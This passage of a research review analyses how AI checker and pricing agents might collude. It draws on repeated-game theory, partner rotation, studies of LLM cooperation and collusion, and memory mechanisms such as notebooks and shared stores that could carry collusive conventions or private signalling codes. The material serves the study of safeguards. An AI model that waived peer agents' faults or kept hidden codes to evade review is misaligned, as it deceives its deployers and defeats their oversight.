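| 10% | 9.6 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the trigger-strategy threshold of 0.5 predicts, cooperating in most rounds at continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75 and hardly ever at 0.25. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the shortest matches, where it had the least to gain from cooperating.

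Part of the increase may come from the larger share of opening moves in short matches, though Payne and Alloui-Cros see it as a failure to adapt. About three quarters of all moves in the shortest matches are opening moves, compared with about a tenth in the longest. A model that nearly always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore appear more cooperative when matches are short, even if it ignores the horizon. GPT-4o mini's 96% covers only two phases of that tournament, because it then died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and the mix of opponents changed as the tournament went on, so small differences in the table mean little. The fall from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

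Newer models distinguish clearly between one meeting and several, but not between different chances of meeting again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were told to maximise their own points. In a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the models averaged 1.10 points when they met only once. Nearly all the cooperation in those single games came from GPT-4o, the oldest model.

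When the same partners kept meeting, average payoffs per round rose to 1.86 at a continuation probability of 0.7 (3.3 expected rounds), 1.77 at 0.8 (5 rounds) and 1.84 at 0.9 (10 rounds). Tripling the expected length made no clear difference. This is consistent with the theory, because all three probabilities are above the threshold for these payoffs, which is again 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues did not test any value between 0 and 0.5, where cooperation should break down.

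People, unlike these models, cooperate more as the continuation probability rises further above the threshold. Shortening an expected relationship from ten rounds to three or four might therefore reduce collusion between people but not between these models. To reduce collusion between the models, a deployer may have to shorten the relationship enough to bring the continuation probability below the threshold.

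### A fixed end date as a safeguard

An announced end after ten reviews stops all leniency only if both checkers apply backward induction all the way to the first review. If they instead cooperate until the last round, they waive 18 of the 20 faults and report two, so the end date reduces the harm by only a tenth.

Ending the relationship after a single review could achieve much more. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in a single game, which for the checkers would mean reporting faults. But one-review sessions still form a repeated game if the checkers keep notes, read a shared log or expect to meet again. The checkers may also waive faults in their first review, with an empty context, if training taught them to start leniently, as it taught the PPO airlines to start with high prices.

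The checkers also have to believe the date. If they can see from their records that the operator renewed the last three "final" contracts, they have good reason to expect a fourth renewal. The horizon they infer from those records then matters more than the one stated in the prompt.

The experiments with language models provide only indirect evidence on this safeguard, because cooperation in them harmed nobody outside the game. A model that cooperates in the last round might still refuse to hide a fault from its deployer, and a model that defects in an abstract game might still be lenient in a code review, which it may not treat as a game. None of the four studies includes the leading models of late 2026.

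A test of one model may also be a poor guide to how its successor behaves. In Affonso's results, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. If an operator upgraded from the older Gemini model to the newer one and changed nothing else, an end date that had seemed to prevent leniency could now affect only the last review.

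## Fixed partners and rotated partners

An operator can also shorten two agents' future together, without ending either agent's work, by giving each a new partner. Suppose the two checkers join a pool of N checkers, and the operator pairs them at random for each review. If A reports B's fault today, B may have no chance to retaliate for weeks, so rotation should weaken the threat that keeps both silent. The size of this effect depends on what the checkers know about each other and, if they are still learning, on how changing partners affects what they learn.

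### The largest pool that a grudge can hold together

Suppose the checkers recognise and remember their partners. Each one waives a partner's faults until that partner reports it. From then on it reports that partner whenever they meet, but goes on waiving for everyone else. If A reports B, A gains T−R once. In each later round A meets B with probability 1/(N−1), and at those meetings it gets P instead of R. Its expected loss is

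[(R−P)/(N−1)]·(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = [(R−P)/(N−1)]·[δ/(1−δ)].

The grudge deters A when this loss is at least T−R, which rearranges to

N−1 ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]·(R−P)/(T−R).

For the checkers, R−P and T−R are both 2, so the last factor is 1. At δ = 0.98 the right-hand side is 49, so pools of up to 50 agents can sustain the convention. With N = 2 the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as for a fixed pair.

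In a pool of 50, a checker can expect to meet any given partner only once more. That is enough to sustain collusion here, because one lost favour cancels the gain from one report. With these payoffs, the largest pool that can sustain collusion equals the expected number of rounds, so it is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Rotation gives little protection if the agents stay in service for many more rounds than the pool has members. If the deployer raises the lone reporter's payoff from 5 to 9, the largest pool at δ = 0.98 falls from 50 to 16 (the number must be even for everyone to have a partner).

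*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this theory, gives the general result that partner-by-partner grudges work when (1−δ)N is small, which means that each pair meets often.

A record that the whole pool can read removes the limit. If every checker reports any agent that has ever reported a partner in good standing, A loses 2 in every round after making such a report, whomever it meets. The threshold then returns to 0.5 for a pool of any size, so rotation with a shared log can leave the agents with the same incentives as a fixed pair.

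The log has this effect only if agents cannot choose what it shows about them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that sufficiently long-lived players who are matched at random cannot sustain cooperation if they disclose their past selectively. A record is also less effective if players can leave and return under another name. Wolitzky describes a result by Friedman and Resnick for this case. If players sometimes make mistakes, the amount they can earn by cooperating is limited, however patient they are, because nobody can punish an established player below the payoff of a newcomer.

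### Punishment that spreads through strangers

Agents may have no record and no idea whom they are working with. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can still sustain cooperation when each member knows only its own experience. It does so through contagion, where each checker waives until a partner reports it, then reports everyone it meets. If A reports B, B reports its next partner, that partner reports another, and the punishment eventually reaches A through agents it has never met.

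A pool of four shows how this works. After A reports B, both of them report in every later round. With probability 1/3 they meet each other next, and nobody new joins them. With probability 2/3 they meet the other two checkers, who then start reporting as well. If V is A's expected total from the round after the breach,

V = (1/3)(1 + δV) + (2/3)[5 + δ/(1−δ)].

Contagion deters A when 3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δV, so δ must be at least about 0.69. A private grudge in the same pool requires δ to be at least 0.75, because it punishes A only when A meets B.

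The difference is wider in a larger pool. In a pool of 50, the number of reporting checkers roughly doubles each round at first. On average, about half the pool is reporting four rounds after the breach, and nearly all of it after seven. By this estimate, contagion deters a breach once δ reaches a little under 0.9, whereas a private grudge needs a δ of 0.98. Wolitzky notes that the spread of contagion depends on the logarithm of the pool's size, so (1−δ)·log N has to be small, rather than (1−δ)N.

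*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains a weakness in this threat. After B's first bad experience, nearly everyone else is still lenient, so B may prefer to keep waiving, which slows the spread and preserves the favours B receives. With the checkers' payoffs, the threat still works in a pool of four, because waiving for a lenient partner lowers B's payoff by 2 now and raises it by less than 1.4 later. In general, though, Kandori's theorem requires a heavy loss for anyone who cooperates with a defector, and in a large pool that loss has to be implausibly large.

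Glenn Ellison removed this requirement in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In his version, everyone sees a random public signal after each round, and with some probability it ends the punishment and returns the whole pool to cooperation. He set that probability so that a player is indifferent about starting the contagion. Once it has started, a player does better by spreading it, because one more defector makes less difference when others are already defecting.

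Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players can do without the signal by treating the rounds as several separate games, so that a defection in one game has no effect on the others. If the checkers at δ = 0.98 treat every sixth round as part of the same game, the effective δ within each game is 0.98⁶, or about 0.89.

The amnesty also protects the convention against mistakes. In Kandori's version, a single mistaken report eventually ends all leniency. With Ellison's signal, the pool recovers, and agents cooperate in almost every round if errors are rare and independent.

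These results depend on agents having an incentive to punish. A checker gains by reporting no matter what its partner does, but in other pairings an agent can lose by punishing. In Pei's example, sellers choose high or low effort and buyers choose whether to trust them. A buyer that has met one bad seller still expects the next to be honest, so it loses by refusing to trust, and simple contagion fails. Deb and González-Díaz found an equilibrium that works in a large community, but its players must delay punishment until a long opening phase has ended. A pool in which one group of AI agents writes code and another accepts or rejects it may face the same difficulty.

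### What a few honest checkers do to a large pool

Contagion is much less robust to agents that never cooperate. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies large anonymous groups in which each player may be a fixed type that always defects. In the checkers' pool, such a player would be an agent that reports every fault, which is what the deployer wants.

Suppose each checker independently has a 10% chance of being such an honest reporter, and nobody knows how many there are. In a large pool, one more honest reporter barely changes what the others see, so a lenient checker could start reporting everything and provoke hardly any extra punishment. Reporting also earns a higher reward at each meeting, so the checker gains by switching unless it was already reporting nearly all the time. Cooperation therefore collapses as the pool grows, however patient the agents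 are.

The pool may have to be very large. With the checkers' payoffs and a 10% chance of honesty, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that in a pool of 1,000 the other checkers can waive in at most about a quarter of rounds. In a pool of 100 the limit is over three quarters, which would give a deployer little reassurance. These figures are upper limits, so actual leniency could be much lower.

If agents recognise each other, collusion in a small pool can survive some honest reporters, because the other agents can keep colluding in pairs. Wolitzky describes a second theorem for the case in which (1−δ)N is large. Each pair then meets too rarely for players to deter defection by punishing it in later meetings, and a small chance of honest reporters again prevents cooperation. The result still holds if each player also sees the latest actions of a few others chosen at random.

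When partners rotate, gossip can restore cooperation by letting each agent share its opinion of every other member before they act. The amount of information each can share grows with the size of the pool. A message channel may therefore increase collusion more in a rotating pool than between two fixed partners, who already see each other's behaviour.

### People under rotation

Kandori showed that strangers can cooperate, but in laboratory experiments they mostly haven't. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) had groups of 6 or 14 students play a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. As in the checkers' game, the gain from defecting on a cooperator equalled the loss from mutual defection. The payoffs allowed full cooperation in equilibrium even under anonymous random matching. After each round the students saw a random number,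 which they could have used to coordinate an amnesty.

Students with fixed and random partners behaved similarly at first. With experience, those in fixed pairs came to cooperate, while those who changed partners every round soon settled into defection. Some of the students who changed partners were willing to cooperate if others did, and a few tried to get their group to cooperate. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to random pairing, cooperation broke down immediately. Cooperation was little higher in smaller groups or in groups whose members saw information about their current opponent's past.

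That last result suggests that a shared record is less useful to people than it could be in theory. This finding may not carry over to software agents, which can easily read a complete log.

A later experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap over 100 rounds. People cooperated in 56.1% of choices with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. In both experiments, cooperation harmed nobody outside the game.

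Klaus Abbink's bribery experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy* (2004), is closer to collusion against a deployer. The German federal government had recently introduced regular staff rotation to prevent corruption. Abbink paired subjects as a potential briber and a public official, and either kept the pairs fixed or re-matched them at random every round. Rotation significantly reduced the size of bribes and the number of inefficient decisions they caused.

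Rules on company auditors apply the same idea over years instead of rounds. Since 2016, European Union law has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. The US General Accounting Office concluded in a 2003 study that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditors' independence, given the extra expense and the loss of the previous auditor's knowledge of the company.

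Rotating AI checkers could have a similar drawback if each new partner works on a different codebase. Yang and colleagues' review agents did worse on bugs that required knowledge of distant parts of the code, so a checker that keeps changing codebases may miss more faults even if it never colludes.

### A randomised test with learning sellers

The theory of grudges and contagion assumes that agents respond to what their partners did. Pricing algorithms can also learn high prices without responding in this way, and rotation might affect that process differently. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this with four agents. They registered their main hypothesis and analysis in September 2026, before the main runs.

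The agents set prices in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues' sellers, with 33 possible prices. Each agent combined a Q-learning table with a small language model, but the table had so much weight that the language model could not override the table's highest-rated price. Each run had 16 two-seller markets operating in parallel for 8,000 rounds, divided into episodes. An episode had a 98% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted 50 rounds on average.

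In the fixed condition, A always faced B and C always faced D. In the reshuffled condition, the experimenters randomly re-paired the agents after every episode. They also varied whether sellers could see their rival's last price and whether they could exchange messages. The messages made no difference, because the agents wrote almost the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

Fixed partners raised the profit-based collusion index by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), averaged over all of training. The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. The 0.27 increase corresponds to a rise in prices of about 17% of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly level.

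The table shows the index with the rival's price visible and with it hidden. The million-round runs used only the Q-learning part of the agent, with exploration that faded more slowly and no messages.

| Rival's price | Training | Fixed partner | Reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Average over 8,000 rounds | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Hidden | Average over 8,000 rounds | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Visible | After a million rounds | 0.86 | 0.79 |
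| Hidden | After a million rounds | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Random pricing would score about 0.38 in this market, because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. The sellers started at roughly that level. When prices were hidden, scores rose with fixed partners and fell with reshuffled partners, so the gap is partly due to rotation lowering scores and not only to fixed pairing raising them.

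A seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so punishment cannot explain the gap between fixed and rotated sellers when prices were hidden. That gap lasted for as long as Arslan and colleagues trained the sellers. When prices were visible, rotation mainly delayed the rise in prices. The difference was no longer statistically clear by the end of the 8,000 rounds, and after a million rounds the rotated sellers were charging nearly as much as the fixed ones.

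Customers gained less from rotation than these indexes suggest. Reshuffled sellers often settled on unequal prices, which lowers consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond the price they pay) at a given level of joint profit. Over the last part of the 8,000 rounds, with prices hidden and no messages, consumer surplus was 0.63 with reshuffling and 0.54 without it. It would have been about 0.72 at competitive prices and 0.33 at the monopoly price.

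### One partner or several

Reshuffling changes an agent's partner and also mixes the price histories that the agent sees after an episode ends. To separate these effects, Arslan and colleagues ran the design with only two Q-learning sellers, so that reshuffling always returned the same partner. Over 25 sets of runs, the difference was −0.025, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.015 that includes zero. This is good evidence that the effect comes from changing partners rather than from mixing price histories.

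Giving sellers a one-in-four chance of being re-paired after each episode lowered the index as much as re-pairing them after every episode did.

Because of a programming error, each seller in some runs kept about three permanent partners in different markets. Compared with fully reshuffled sellers, these sellers scored only 0.05 higher (interval −0.07 to 0.17), while sellers with a single permanent partner scored 0.23 higher. Having one exclusive partner seems to matter more than how long a partnership lasts. But this result comes from five unplanned sets of runs, and the interval is too wide to show that three permanent partners are equivalent to full rotation.

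The pool-size formula predicts a much smaller effect, since it allows patient agents to sustain a convention among dozens of partners. But it assumes that agents recognise each partner and keep a separate record for each. Arslan and colleagues' sellers could not identify their rivals and used one table for all of them. A seller with three partners may learn the best reply to their average behaviour. Alternatively, two sellers that always meet may develop correlated value estimates (spontaneous coupling), which rotation would disrupt. The evidence fits both explanations. Agents that recognise their partners could sustain collusion nearly as well with three permanent partners as with one.

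### Rotation before and after training

Rotation can also begin after training, when an agent that learned with one partner is deployed with others. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning sellers that remembered one round of prices. With their training partners, the sellers reached a profit-based collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues then froze the sellers' Q-tables, so that they stopped learning, and paired each seller with one from a separate training run. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the new pairs played.

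Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which an algorithm learns details of its training situation that do not apply elsewhere. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but react quite differently to a price cut. When sellers from different pairs met, each reacted in ways the other had not learned to respond to, and they drifted to some other set of prices. If the sellers could keep learning, they eventually returned to fairly high prices, but Eschenbaum and colleagues consider this too slow to be practical in a real market.

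By contrast, sellers that saw only their own last price earned almost exactly the same with a stranger as with their training partner in the settings where they had learned to charge high prices, mainly those with higher costs. These sellers never saw their rival's prices, so they could not have learned detailed reactions to that rival.

Arslan and colleagues found the same contrast when they gave sellers trained in fixed pairs a different partner. With visible prices, coordination largely broke down and the index fell by 0.33, but with hidden prices it fell by only 0.02. Rotation during training had the opposite pattern. Sellers that could see prices learned to charge nearly as much under long rotation as in fixed pairs, while sellers that could not see them never learned to charge high prices under rotation.

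An operator that rotates partners only after deployment may therefore miss the high prices that rotation during training would have prevented. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn instead, based on their results, that firms could make collusion robust to new partners by choosing similar, simpler designs for their algorithms, even if the algorithms had not trained together.

### Language models with changing partners

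Arslan and colleagues also let language models set prices directly, without any training in the market. Each model played 500 rounds and could read its own most recent 30. They either kept the pairs fixed or re-paired four copies of the model after every round. They did not tell the models that the rival might change. The table gives the profit index over the last 100 rounds.

| Model | Rival's price | Fixed partner | New pairing each round |
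|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left out | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeat | Left out | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Left out | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shown | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeat | Shown | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Shown | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Left out | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Left out | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Rotation consistently lowered the Qwen models' prices when the prompt left out the rival's price. When the prompt showed that price, the effect on the 7B model disappeared in the repeat experiment. The two models from other developers charged high prices whoever they faced, possibly because they were not responding to the market, so rotating them did not protect customers.

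A model could have calculated its rival's price from its own sales, so leaving the price out did not really hide it. Part of rotation's effect came from confusing histories, because a re-paired model saw 30 rounds with several rivals mixed together. When Arslan and colleagues showed the 7B model only its earlier rounds with its current partner, the index under rotation rose from 0.04 to 0.25, which closed about half the gap with fixed partners. An operator that rotates agents but sorts their notes by partner may lose part of the benefit.

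*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with the people in Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiment. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with shuffled partners, and none of the models showed a comparable drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, Falcon 7B stayed above 87%, and Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%.

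The comparison has several weaknesses. In the shuffled condition the models faced an agent without memory, so changing partners was not the only difference. The prompt also told the models they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have discouraged them from reasoning about the future. All five models are small and far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Still, the results show that telling a model its partner will change does not always make it behave as people do.

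It is not known whether punishment could spread through a pool of language models. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a test of social behaviour in groups of agents, reports that models trained to follow instructions are often reluctant to retaliate even against the partner that exploited them. Such models would spread punishment poorly, because contagion requires them to punish partners that have done nothing wrong. A pool of them could still be lenient, because an agent that waives every fault by default needs no threat of punishment to keep doing so.

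## Forms and length of memory in language-model agents

A language model can return a partner's favour only if it has information about what the partner did. The model keeps nothing between calls, so this information must come from text that the surrounding software supplies or from weights trained on past interactions. Two checkers' shared history may therefore exist in several places at once, and an operator who clears one of them leaves the others intact.

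### Where agents keep the past

| Form | Contents | Readers | When it loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, messages, tool results, the agent's own earlier output | That agent, and anyone with the logs | At every step |
| Compacted summary | A shorter version of the older context | That agent, and anyone with the logs | In place of the text it summarises |
| Retrieval store | Documents, old conversations, facts extracted from them | Any agent with search access | When a search finds it |
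| Private notebook | Notes the agent writes for itself | That agent and the operator | Usually at the start of a task |
| Shared files | Instructions and notes from several agents or people | Every agent with access, and the operator | When an agent opens them |
| Weights | Habits from training | Nobody can read them as text, but every copy of the model runs on them | Always |

Within one continuous context, checker A can see each of B's decisions word for word, so it has all the history that a trigger strategy needs. That context can outlast the session. According to *Agent memory*, a 2026 overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, OpenAI's Conversations API can store a whole conversation, including tool results, for use in a later session or job.

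When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the software can replace the older part with a summary. Developers call this compaction. AAIF warns that a mistaken conclusion can remain in the summary after the evidence for it has been removed, and a convention could persist in the same way. A summary might reduce ten reviews in which B waived A's faults to "B is easy to work with, a light check is enough". A would then stay lenient even though its context no longer mentions any waived faults.

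Retrieval returns only memories that match a search. If A searches for B's name before each review, it recovers its history with B, even if it has worked with twenty other agents since. If it searches only for the code under review, it may never retrieve that history. Some products also extract facts from conversations and store them separately. Mem0, for example, keeps separate layers for a session, a user and a whole organisation, so a remark about B that reached the organisation layer could influence agents that have never worked with B.

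Private notebooks are the most direct way for an agent to carry a relationship from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a directory of files that Claude can read and edit across conversations. When a developer turns the tool on, the system prompt automatically includes instructions to check this directory before doing anything else, and to record progress because the context might disappear at any moment. A checker that had noted B's last three favours would read about them before it saw B's next piece of work. The files are kept in the customer's own storage, so the operator can read them too.

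Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with an empty context but carries over two kinds of file. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instructions that people write from "auto memory", which is notes Claude writes itself. AAIF points out that if a system stores both kinds without clearly distinguishing them, an agent's inference can gain the authority of an approved rule. A note such as "skip the full test on B's changes" could then be mistaken for company policy.

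Shared files let a convention reach agents that took no part in forming it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how an operator can attach up to eight "memory stores" to a session. Each is a folder of text documents that the agent can read and change unless the operator makes it read-only. Changes made in one session reach the other sessions that share the store. Two checkers with no message channel could therefore leave notes for each other, and a new agent could learn their conventions from the files. Such transfer is largely the feature's purpose, since Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents it as a way for agents to share what they have learned.

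These stores also keep old versions of each document for at least 30 days. An agent that opens the folder sees only the current text, but the operator can look up earlier versions. If A deleted an entry that showed B's breach, the overseer could still find it, but B could not.

Memory can also spread without any agent deciding to share it. Claude Tag, which works in a team's chat channels, keeps memory by channel, but notes from public channels are available across the workspace, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns, including workflows that several agents have converged on, and rewrites the agents' memory with or without human approval. Such a workflow might be good practice or a habit of approving each other's work. If the process could not distinguish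 the two, it would spread the habit to every agent that reads the memory store.

No one has reported this happening with a collusive habit, but false memories have persisted in a comparable way. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a working system whose automatic memory file held three false but plausible entries until an audit found them. They argue that operators should decide explicitly which notes become shared and keep a record of those they reject. Their evidence comes from one system and does not show how often such errors occur.

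### Agreeing, cooperating and colluding

Experiments on memory measure different things under similar names. In some, agents only have to agree on a label, such as a name for an object. They earn a reward when their choices match, so once they agree, no agent gains by changing its choice. Each agent needs memory only to predict what the others will choose.

Agreement is not enough in a dilemma, and memory matters because it lets players respond to a breach. Collusion against an overseer usually has one or both of these structures, but it also requires agents to be willing to act against their deployers. The experiments below measure agreement or cooperation, and none includes an overseer whom the agents could harm.

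### Cooperation with recall of 0 to 80 rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. They told the models there was a 99% chance of another round with the same partners and asked them to maximise their long-run total. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move. They ran each combination of model, game and memory length three times.

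One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The Trust Game was a variant of it with unequal payoffs. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and claiming 5 counts as cooperation. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it takes another 2 points from the other.

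The δ of 0.99 in the prompt is well above the threshold for sustaining cooperation in each of the four games. The trigger-strategy formula puts that threshold at 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the Public Goods Game, 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma and at most 0.625 in the Trust Game. The trigger strategy needs only one round of recall, so the theory gives no reason to expect less cooperation as recall grows.

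Cooperation nevertheless fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in six of them, by the number of rounds the models could see.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
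| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As recall increased from 2 to 80 rounds, the 18 declines in cooperation ranged from 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the Trust Game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, mostly between 3 and 5 rounds of recall.

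The other ten combinations of model and game stayed cooperative. They are five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Public Goods Game, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma, and Qwen in the Trust Game. Most cooperated far less with no recall, and Qwen fell to 90.2% in the Trust Game with ten rounds of recall, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe all ten as at least 95% cooperative at every recall length. No model was stable in all four games, so a model's result in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

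### Why longer recall lowered cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long memory keeps both in the prompt for dozens of rounds, so the model continues the pattern. For example, Gemma-3-12B tried to restart cooperation when it had two rounds in its prompt, but with 80 rounds of mostly defection it reasoned that its opponent would never change.

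To separate the length of the record from its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the Trust Game, this raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma. Cooperation recovered only to 36.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 45.4% for Mistral-7B. Length alone therefore does not explain the decline.

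All five models cooperated more with the invented records than with a plain recall of two rounds, under which Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 50.8% of the time. The records therefore did more than hide old defections. A long memory full of cooperation supports cooperation better than a short memory does, and two checkers that have waived each other's faults from the start would have such a memory.

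In another test, Liu and colleagues told the models to give their move without written reasoning. With a recall of 80, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in every round of the Trust Game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Qwen's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% as recall grew from 2 to 80, and Gemma's contribution rate in the Public Goods Game with a recall of 80 fell from 53% to zero. Without written reasoning, some models seem to repeat one move, whether or not it is cooperative.

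When recall rose from 2 to 80, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning, and words about risk and betrayal became slightly rarer. In the ten stable combinations, the models wrote more about the future. Word counts cannot show whether the words caused the choices, so Liu and colleagues tried to change the reasoning directly.

Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game raised its cooperation in that game from 50.3% to 99.9% with a recall of 80. It also raised cooperation in three games outside the training data: from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. However, some Traveler's Dilemma runs at other recall lengths still collapsed into defection.

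Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their reasoning, not for the move, but 98% of reasoning in this style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as to think ahead. Under either explanation, the transfer matters to a deployer because a habit learned in one task appeared in others without notes or messages to carry it. Training that rewards leniency in one kind of review could therefore affect other kinds.

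### When partners remember different amounts

An operator may also pair a short-memory agent with a long-memory one. Liu and colleagues did this in the Trust Game with recalls of 2 and 80. The short-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 32.3% of rounds and the long-memory copy in 4.2%. When two short-memory copies were paired, they cooperated in 45.2%. In the other four models, the long-memory copy also cooperated less than its short-memory partner. Press and Dyson's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what a player can gain from extra memory, not how a language model reacts to a longer prompt.

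The Public Goods Game gave less regular results. When two of the three Llama-4-Scout players had the long memory, the group cooperated in 90.1% of cases, more than when all three had the short memory (82.6%) or the long memory (45.8%). The ranking is uncertain because each setup had only three runs and the results differed widely between runs.

These results do not show that long memory prevents collusion. The decline in cooperation depended on defections entering the record, and a pair that never breaks its convention would add none. Cutting recall from 80 rounds to two would have increased cooperation in most of these settings. Removing recall completely nearly ended cooperation in the Trust Game, but six of the seven models still cooperated in 36–82% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. All seven are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may handle a long record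 differently.

### Notebooks and shared codes

Agents can use a private code only if they remember what each signal means. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested how the form of memory affects this ability in a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis devised to study how conventions arise. A sender and a receiver see the same four objects, drawn from a set of eight that differ in colour, shape and size. Only the sender knows which one is the target. It sends a short string of letters with no agreed meaning, and the receiver guesses the target. Both then learn the answer.

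Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds. In all five designs they could see their last 20 rounds, and four of the designs added something else. The table gives the receiver's accuracy over the last 50 rounds when the sender could choose among 27 messages. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Addition to the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A shared board, on which the software lists the codes that have worked | 82.7% |
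| Nothing | 66.0% |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, which the agent rewrites each round | 65.3% |
| A private list with ten slots, which the agent edits one at a time | 52.7% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46.0% |

In this comparison, agents with a notebook did no better than agents without one. The paper's main result comes from a later test with 25 possible messages, each two letters long instead of three. In that test, agents with a notebook reached 86.7%, with little variation between runs, while agents without one averaged 74.7%. The notebook result was the most reliable coordination in the study, but it rests on three runs, and Talebirad and colleagues did not test the shared board with the shorter messages.

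A notebook seems to help most when agents must track many possible codes. With 64 messages, agents without a notebook scored 52% whether they saw 20 or 40 past rounds, while agents with a notebook scored 94% and saw only ten. Each figure comes from a single run. An agent that writes down what a code means no longer needs to see the rounds where it learned this, so an operator who shortens the visible history but leaves the notebook in place may do little to weaken the code.

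Notes can also damage a convention. The ten-slot lists filled with outdated and conflicting entries. Some senders with notebooks reassigned a code to a new object, which made the receiver's notes wrong. These changes may explain why accuracy fell late in some runs.

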